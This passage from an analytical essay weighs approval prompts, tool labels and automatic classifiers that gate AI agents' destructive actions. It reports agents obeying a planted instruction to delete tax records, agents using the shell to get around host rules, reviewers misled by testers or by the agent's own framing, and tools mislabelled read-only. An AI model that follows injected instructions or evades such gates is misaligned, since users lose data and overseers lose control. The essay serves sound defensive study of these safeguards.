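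Yao and colleagues also tested whether such an annotation prevents harm when the host ignores it. A user asked an agent to delete a note called "old draft", and the agent also encountered a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025". The deletion tool was annotated as destructive but had no other protection. Four of the five inexpensive models tested tried to delete the tax records. Across all five models and four developer kits, the agent tried in 180 of 400 runs and succeeded every time it tried.

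They then calculated what would happen if everyone changed one default:

| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses the call | User asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's label says it is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

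The first two columns are shares of pairs with a destructive tool, and the last is a share of pairs with a tool the extractor had wrongly flagged. Refusals in the first row are slightly higher than in the previous table because they include calls the user had already approved in the host.

The third row applies MCP's cautious default everywhere. This would stop far more unapproved calls than better support for servers' questions would, because most destructive tools never send the user a question. Having the tools themselves reject any call without confirmed approval would stop every unapproved call, but it would also make most destructive tools unusable in most applications. In some of these cases, the server would reject a call even though the user had already clicked "allow" in the host, because it can't detect that approval.

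The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose annotations declare them read-only or non-destructive. The cautious default can't correct a label that is present and wrong. The 5.4% covers only tools that the rule-based extractor flagged. When Yao and colleagues added the destructive tools it overlooked, the share rose to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

The 82.6% figure also needs care because it covers only tools that looked destructive enough for the extractor to flag but turned out not to be. The share of *all* harmless tools with a prompt could be quite different, since developers may be more willing to mark an obvious lookup as read-only.

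### Pairs are not calls or users

These percentages count every application equally, whether it has a thousand users or ten million, so they don't measure how often something happens to a person. If there were only two applications, one with 999,000 users that prompts for approval and one with 1,000 users that doesn't, half of the pairs would have no approval step, but only one user in 1,000 would be affected.

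The unapproved share therefore depends heavily on which applications are counted. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, it fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. When they counted all 41 open-source hosts, including developer kits, it rose to 74.9%. None of the three figures is the true one, because each measures the share for a different list of applications.

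Counting pairs also leaves out how often agents call each tool and whether users change their settings. A person can turn approval on in an application that ships without it, or click "always allow" in one that prompts for it. The increase from 32.5% to 82.6% means prompts would appear in about two and a half times as many pairs with a harmless tool. The number of prompts per day could grow by much more or much less, depending on how often agents call the affected tools.

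The comparison between rows is more reliable than the individual rows. Whatever the list of applications, prompting for unlabeled tools removes most of the unapproved pairs, but it also means prompting for most of the harmless tools.

### Guessing instead of assuming

A host can check each unlabeled tool for signs of danger instead of treating them all the same way. But it may then assume a tool is safe just because it found none.

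Yao and colleagues' extractor missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories. Some of these misses happened because the extractor reads source code and didn't recognize many tools that developers had registered through a wrapper or generated from a table. A host wouldn't have that problem, since the server sends it a list of tools. But the extractor also failed to flag 134 (71%) of the 188 destructive tools that it recognized as tools.

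With a miss rate that high, a clean result is very weak evidence that a tool is harmless. Even if the extractor never flagged a harmless tool, it would leave 265 destructive tools unflagged along with 1,200 harmless ones, so an unflagged tool would still have an 18% chance of being destructive, down from 21% before the check. Both figures are above 0.11, so a host with that threshold and a 90% catch rate should prompt in either case.

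Documentation can also make a tool look safer to a host than it is. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database", but its code runs any statement it receives and saves the changes. Another tool submits orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order first, but the code contains no approval step. A host that relied on the description might skip its own prompt to avoid asking the user twice.

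Of the mismatches found, 24.8% were side effects that the description didn't mention. In the same collection, 11.3% of tools had no description, and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports that only 7% of descriptions contain any security guidance.

Language models that read the code seem to err in the opposite direction. In the sample of tools that human annotators checked for Yao and colleagues, all five disagreements were over actions that only the models had called destructive. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the models had labeled 48 of the 60 tools destructive. If they had been equally likely to be wrong about every tool, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that all five disagreements were of this kind.

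If the tendency is real, it suits unlabeled tools fairly well, because a model's false alarms produce prompts that somebody will eventually question, while the rule-based extractor's misses stay hidden. But the models had the source code, and a host connected to a remote server usually has only the tool's name, description and input schema.

### Who pays for each error

In practice, different people bear the losses from the two errors, and they have different reasons to prefer one label over the other. The single sum used so far leaves out this difference.

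| | Pays for a needless prompt | Pays for a missing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool author | Complaints and lost users | Reputation, if anyone traces the harm to the label |
| Host maker | Complaints and lost users | Reputation, perhaps legal claims |
| User | Time and attention, every day | Data or money, rarely |
| Third party | Nothing | Data, money or time |

Users see approval prompts every day but may never see the harm from a wrong label, so a tool's author has more reason to label it safe than dangerous. swarup-padhi-glean (2026), in *[Plugin] Mark run_tool read-only when HITL gates it* gives an unusually open account of such a choice. The plugin's `run_tool` can perform write actions, which the plugin asks the user to approve. Hosts such as Codex and Claude added their own prompt, so users had to approve the same action twice. The developer fixed this by labeling `run_tool` read-only.

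The change applies the read-only label only when the plugin's own prompt is switched on and the host can show it, because otherwise write actions would run without approval. The user still gets one prompt, but the label is false, and anything else that relies on it will be wrong. For example, a company that allowed only read-only tools during a code freeze would let `run_tool` through.

Most tool authors don't seem to misuse labels at present. Going by the 5.4% figure, about one in 20 of the destructive tools in the sample is labeled safe and has no confirmation of its own. However, those authors were writing for hosts that mostly ignored the destructive hint, so a false label gained them little. If every host began to prompt for unlabeled tools, marking a tool read-only would become the quickest way to stop users from complaining, even for tools that do more than read. The cautious default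 would then cause some under-labeling, which Yao and colleagues' calculation leaves out because it holds the labels fixed.

Host makers face much the same pressure. Users complain about needless prompts on the host makers' own forums, but when an agent deletes something, the host maker can often blame the server, the model or the user's settings. Amazon, for example, blamed a misconfigured role for the outage involving Kiro. A host maker that sells to large companies may prefer more prompts, because those customers ask for more control.

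Treating an unlabeled tool as dangerous gives users a small annoyance every day in the form of prompts, while treating it as safe exposes them to a large, uncertain loss that usually hasn't happened yet. Users may naturally give the prompts too much weight. But they also know things nobody else does, such as whether the database holds customer records or test data, so a user who considers both risks is well placed to choose the default for a particular server.

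Third parties would want the host to assume every unlabeled tool is dangerous, since they don't have to answer the prompts. The customers of the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS, for example, had no say in how its coding agent was set up. The default can't be based on third parties' interests alone either, because the host would then ask about everything and soon wear out the person answering.

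Checking labels before anyone can use a tool makes its author bear more of the consequences of a missing or wrong label. OpenAI requires developers who submit plugins to label each tool correctly, and lists wrong or missing labels as a common reason for rejection. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes one such decision. The reviewers found annotations that did not appear to match the tools' behavior, and they wanted every hint set explicitly to true or false, with a justification based on what the tool does. Under this requirement, an author can't get a tool treated as "read-only" by leaving a field blank, and an under-labeled tool can delay the author's launch before it has a chance to damage a stranger's data. The developer first asked whether the rule also applied to `idempotentHint`, which OpenAI's own reference lists as optional.

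## How better evidence and cheaper checks reduce both errors

Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Better evidence and better gates can help without this trade-off. Better evidence moves the scores of harmless and destructive tools further apart, so any given threshold produces fewer errors of both kinds. A better gate catches more unwanted calls or places less burden on each harmless one.

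Comparing both error rates before and after a change shows whether it reduced both errors or traded one for the other. If both rates fell, the change is an improvement no matter how harmful each error is. If one fell and the other rose, whoever made the change accepted more of one error to get less of the other, and the two rates show how much more.

### The price implied by Anthropic's second stage

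The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode has two stages. A fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a yes-or-no answer, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If the filter flags a call, the model reads the same text again and reasons before answering. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and on the 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

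| | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step removes about 95% of the false alarms. But it can only overturn blocks, so it can't catch dangerous actions that the filter let through, and it adds a miss each time it wrongly clears a dangerous action.

Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 1,000 calls, the second stage prevents about 81 false blocks and adds 0.104 misses. It therefore pays off as long as a miss costs less than about 780 false blocks (81 / 0.104). The general formula is:

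break-even price of a miss = (fall in false-alarm rate / rise in miss rate) × (harmless calls / dangerous calls)

The break-even point drops to 77 false blocks if one call in 100 is dangerous, and rises to about 7,800 if one in 10,000 is.

At 50 cents each, 780 false blocks cost $390. An unwanted call in the earlier threshold example cost $5,000, so for a tool like that, the fast filter alone would be the cheaper option.

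The estimate of false blocks per additional miss is uncertain because misses rose by only about five of the 52 actions. The estimate would be about 1,400 if the true increase were three actions, and about 530 if it were eight.

### What a false block costs when the agent can try another way

A false alarm interrupts a person who is watching the agent with a prompt. If the classifier blocks the call instead, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. Anthropic says a false block usually leads to one retry. In the snapshot of Codex that Trębacz and colleagues describe, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of a possible 720.

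When false blocks cost little, that is a reason to block more. If each retry costs five cents of computing, 780 retries cost $39, so the second stage is worthwhile only when a miss costs less than $39.

A single false block only makes the agent retry. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if nobody is there, so false blocks can halt an overnight run. A session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless calls with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

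The alternative also has to be safer than the blocked action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround after a refusal. This matters because agents have used the shell to get around a host's rules. If the user asked for exactly the action that the classifier blocked, there may be no alternative. Codex then lets the user approve that action for a single retry, which the reviewer still checks.

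### Checking what a command does before deciding

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A file in the project, called the Makefile, determines what `clean` deletes, which could be only the build folder or the source code and its history. A reviewer who reads only the request and the command cannot tell these cases apart, wherever the threshold for calling a command dangerous is set.

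*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce CAPER, a system that runs each command before judging it. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container the agent works in, runs the command there with the network off, and holds back the output. It then gives a language model a short report of what happened, including files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

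To test it, they built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request makes the agent run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same reviewing model judged them with different evidence:

| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 71.6% | n/a |
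| Dialogue and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the reviewer saw only the dialogue, it prevented most of the harm by being suspicious of nearly everything. Seeing the observed effects as well reduced both errors, which is an improvement however the two errors are weighted.

A model predicted each command's effects by reading the command and the files it referred to. Using these predictions led to slightly less harm than using observed effects, with harm in four tasks instead of eight, but did not reduce the number of false blocks. If one task in 1,000 were dangerous, using predictions instead of observations would cause about 15,500 additional false blocks for each harmful outcome avoided.

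Better evidence also needs a capable reviewer to reduce both errors. When Wu, Chen and colleagues used a weaker model as the reviewer, evidence from observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

These tasks favor CAPER because the harm never appears in the command. On SABER, a separate benchmark of 682 coding tasks, the gap was smaller. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On the SABER tasks about destroying data, CAPER did no better than auto mode (14.3% versus 13.0%). Its advantage came mostly from reducing other harms, such as tampering with code and leaking information.

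Running commands in the sandbox to gather the extra evidence added only about half a second per allowed command, and computing costs rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task.

CAPER's main limitation is that it can only undo what happens inside the container. It can't try out `send_payment` and take the money back. With the network off, a deletion on a remote server shows up only as an attempted connection. Many MCP tools act on remote services, which would have to offer their own previews, such as Terraform's plan, which lists what a command would create and destroy. A preview can also be wrong if the tool behaves differently the second time, for example because it depends on the date.

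Giving a classifier more text can make its judgments worse. Anthropic's classifier missed more dangerous actions when it could read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools. Anthropic suggests that a longer transcript is harder to read and allows the agent's own framing to influence the classifier. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

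Anthropic later gave the classifier specific facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. After the changes, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. The announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the change, so part of the gain could come from the classifier being stricter rather than better informed.

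### Automatic review compared with human review

The same announcement reports that the 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while auto mode blocked 89% of those commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

A distracted person is a poor substitute for a classifier and also adds little as a backup. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

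The comparison measures only one of the two errors, missed dangerous commands, so a gate that refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. Auto mode's low false-alarm rate on ordinary calls makes it unlikely that the classifier scored higher by blocking indiscriminately, but that rate comes from a different test. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier that judges text to catch.

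Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions that used manual approval and 2.4% of those that used auto mode.

This evidence is closer to everyday use than the experiment with testers, but it is harder to interpret because the percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 auto mode ones. There would then be 6.3 seriously harmful sessions among those flagged under manual approval and 7.2 under auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may work on riskier systems.

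OpenAI's figures for its reviewer are similar to Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, and approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. They warn that testers found ways to mislead it, and that it never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

If automatic review works, it makes over-labeling less costly. In Codex, when a tool's annotations require approval, the call can go to the automatic reviewer instead of a person. Wu, Chen and colleagues put the cost of auto mode's classifier at no more than about a cent per reviewed call. At that price, reviewing all 4,200 monthly calls to the mislabeled `search_tickets` costs about $42, compared with $1,190 in time lost to prompts. Automatic review doesn't help with an under-labeled `delete_records`, because calls to a tool labeled read-only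 may never reach the reviewer. A host with a cheap reviewer should therefore label tools more cautiously than one that has to ask a person.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Independent results are much less favorable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target. Each had a fixed list of items the agent could act on, as well as similar items it had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 changes.

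| | Dangerous changes missed | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Only those the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| All changes, low-risk setting | 88.1% | 9.2% |
| All changes, high-risk setting | 74.7% | 34.8% |

The overall miss rate is higher than the classifier's own because auto mode doesn't send every change to the classifier. Among the changes it reviewed, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones. Blocking three changes in ten at random would have worked about as well. Repeated attempts at the same blocked command inflate the false alarm rate somewhat, but missing 70.3% of the dangerous changes is serious on its own.

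In the high-risk setting, such as a production queue rather than a development one, auto mode missed fewer dangerous changes but blocked almost four times as large a share of harmless ones. It blocked more of both kinds without getting much better at distinguishing authorized targets from forbidden ones. The classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so it often can't determine which of two similarly named jobs belongs to the user.

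Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed forbidden targets next to authorized ones. The results may also differ because somebody had noticed all 52 of Anthropic's actions, and people are more likely to notice a deleted database than a cancelled job with nearly the right name. The 17% could therefore be too low for subtle mistakes.

The stress test used invented tasks, one agent model and the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed. Nobody gave the same requests to human reviewers, who might have done just as badly.

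The various tests of automatic review form a pattern:

| Test | Share of dangerous actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Synthetic oversteps, Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | 90% |
| Planted dangerous commands, auto mode (Anthropic) | 89% |
| Real dangerous actions, auto mode (Anthropic) | 83% |
| Ambiguous requests, auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | 30% |
| Harm hidden inside a tool, auto mode (Wu, Chen and colleagues) | 4% |

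The last test ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own classifier might do better. Even so, automatic review seems to work well when the danger is visible in the command and poorly when it depends on facts elsewhere, such as who owns a job or what a script contains. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much in those cases, because the reviewer would still lack the facts it needs.

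### Matching the response to the risk

A label with only two values leads a host to choose between running a call and asking about it, but hosts have at least five possible responses:

| Response | What it costs | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Nothing | Calls that change and reveal nothing sensitive |
| Run with undo | A short delay and some storage | Changes to local files |
| Automatic review | About a cent and an occasional false block | Frequent calls whose danger shows in the text |
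| Ask a person | Time and attention | Rare calls with large possible losses |
| Refuse | The value of the work | Calls that no approval should allow |

Some systems already combine several of these. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets its agents read freely and edit files in the user's project folders, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. Submitting a job always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewer that approves low-risk actions automatically and high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorized them. Anthropic's auto mode has a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To take one of these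 actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Each boundary between two responses needs its own threshold, because each response carries a different potential loss. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. A failed software test means either that a new change broke something or that the test fails at random. Ignoring a real fault wastes two hours of work, undoing a good change wastes one hour, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. If the chance of a real fault is below 0.125, ignoring the failure loses the least time on average. Above 0.75, undoing the change loses the least, and in between, asking does.

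The middle response, asking, is useful only if it is quick enough. In Mozilla's case, if asking took more than 40 minutes, it would never be the best choice, and a single threshold of 0.33 would replace the two. *CATWAY* (2026), which lets a robot execute a command, ask about it or refuse, also derives one threshold for executing and another for refusing. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) adds that when the consequences of a decision change, the threshold should change but the probability estimate should not, so one estimate can be used with every threshold.

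How well undo works also depends on who decides when to use it. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested YoloFS, the file system that holds back an agent's changes, on their 102 dangerous tasks. It showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left the agent to reverse the bad ones. Three of the 66 tasks in which the agent reversed something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it reversed nothing. A user could still reject the changes afterwards, but would have to notice what the agent had missed.

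Grading risk is harder than sorting tools into two groups. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,108 tools into five levels, from "safe" to "critical". About 94% fell into the lowest two levels, and only six tools were rated critical. A researcher then labeled 150 of the tools without seeing the existing labels. The new labels matched the existing ones exactly for 60% of these tools and were within one level for 77%. Many of the larger disagreements involved access to personal, financial or health data.

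The levels also group together risks that need different responses. Reading sensitive data and making a lasting change both count as "medium", but a backup can help only with the change. A more useful label would record separately whether the tool's effects can be undone, whether they stay on the user's machine, and what data the tool exposes.

Strict refusal can also leave an agent without a tool it needs. Li and colleagues tested a system that picks five tools for each task, then added a filter that limits risky ones. In one of their two collections, among tasks that needed a risky tool, the system offered a suitable one for 49% without the filter and 40% with it. The share was 66% when the system ranked tools by relevance alone.

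A host may want to respond less strictly to an action once it has a good record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends doing this separately for each type of action, because restarting a service is easier to reverse than replacing a credential. It also mentions a proposal to stop asking once people approve about 95% of requests unchanged, but finds no measurement to support that figure. Claude Code's users already approve 97% of all permission prompts, so applying that threshold to all actions together would have removed every prompt, including those for deletions.

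### A tool that is probably harmless but could be catastrophic

Suppose a remote tool called `apply_settings` probably changes only display preferences, but the host assigns a 2% chance that some settings can erase a customer database. If they can, one call in 1,000 would erase it by mistake, causing a $500,000 loss. The expected loss is $10 per call (0.02 × 0.001 × $500,000). With the earlier example's threshold of 0.11, the host would label the tool safe and run every call.

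The tool is remote, so undo isn't available. Suppose automatic review costs one cent and catches 83% of unwanted calls. Asking a person costs 50 cents and catches 60% of the unwanted calls that reach them, about the rate in Yan's experiment. Refusing costs $5, because the user spends five minutes doing the work by hand.

| Response | Cost per call, including expected harm |
|---|---|
| Run | $10.00 |
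| Ask a person only | $4.50 |
| Automatic review only | $1.71 |
| Automatic review, then a person | $1.19 |
| Refuse | $5.00 |

The cheapest response is to use both gates, even though the tool is 98% likely to be harmless. The same costs give a threshold for each step up:

| Cheapest response | Expected loss per call | Probability, if an unwanted call loses $5,000 | Probability, if it loses $500,000 |
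|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Below $0.012 | Below 0.0024 | Below 0.00002 |
| Automatic review | $0.012 to $4.90 | 0.0024 to 0.98 | 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Automatic review, then a person | $4.90 to $66 | Above 0.98 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Refuse | Above $66 | Never | Above 0.13 |

When the possible losses are ordinary, automatic review handles nearly every uncertain tool, and asking a person is worthwhile only if the tool is almost certainly destructive. When the losses could be catastrophic, a 1% chance that the tool is destructive is enough to justify asking a person. No labeler can reliably tell a probability of 0.00002 from zero, so in practice a host should review every tool that could cause catastrophic losses unless somebody has verified that it is harmless.

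The result depends on how much the classifier and the person each catch. If the person catches only 5% of what the classifier lets through, as Anthropic's testers did, asking the person is never the cheapest response, and automatic review alone is best for `apply_settings`. If the classifier catches only 30%, as in the stress test, a person who catches 60% is worth much more, and using both costs $3.31 per call. If the classifier catches only 30% and the person only 5%, the host should refuse the call.

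These calculations also assume that the two gates' errors are independent. A vague request could cause errors at both, which would make the combination less effective than calculated.

A tool that is certainly destructive but loses only $10,000 per unwanted call has the same expected loss of $10, so the table recommends the same response. Reading that tool's code would not change the response, while reading the code of `apply_settings` would probably show that it needs no checks. At the earlier price of $60, reading the code of `apply_settings` pays for itself after about 55 calls. If the code shows that the tool can erase the database, which is unlikely, the host should refuse its calls until somebody removes that ability.

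A single risk level can hide a tool's less likely dangers, because a labeler tends to grade what the tool most likely does. Li and colleagues had three language models grade each tool and sent the tool to a person for review if the grades differed by two levels or more. Two grades of "safe" and one of "critical" would average to roughly "low", but under their rule a person reviews the tool.
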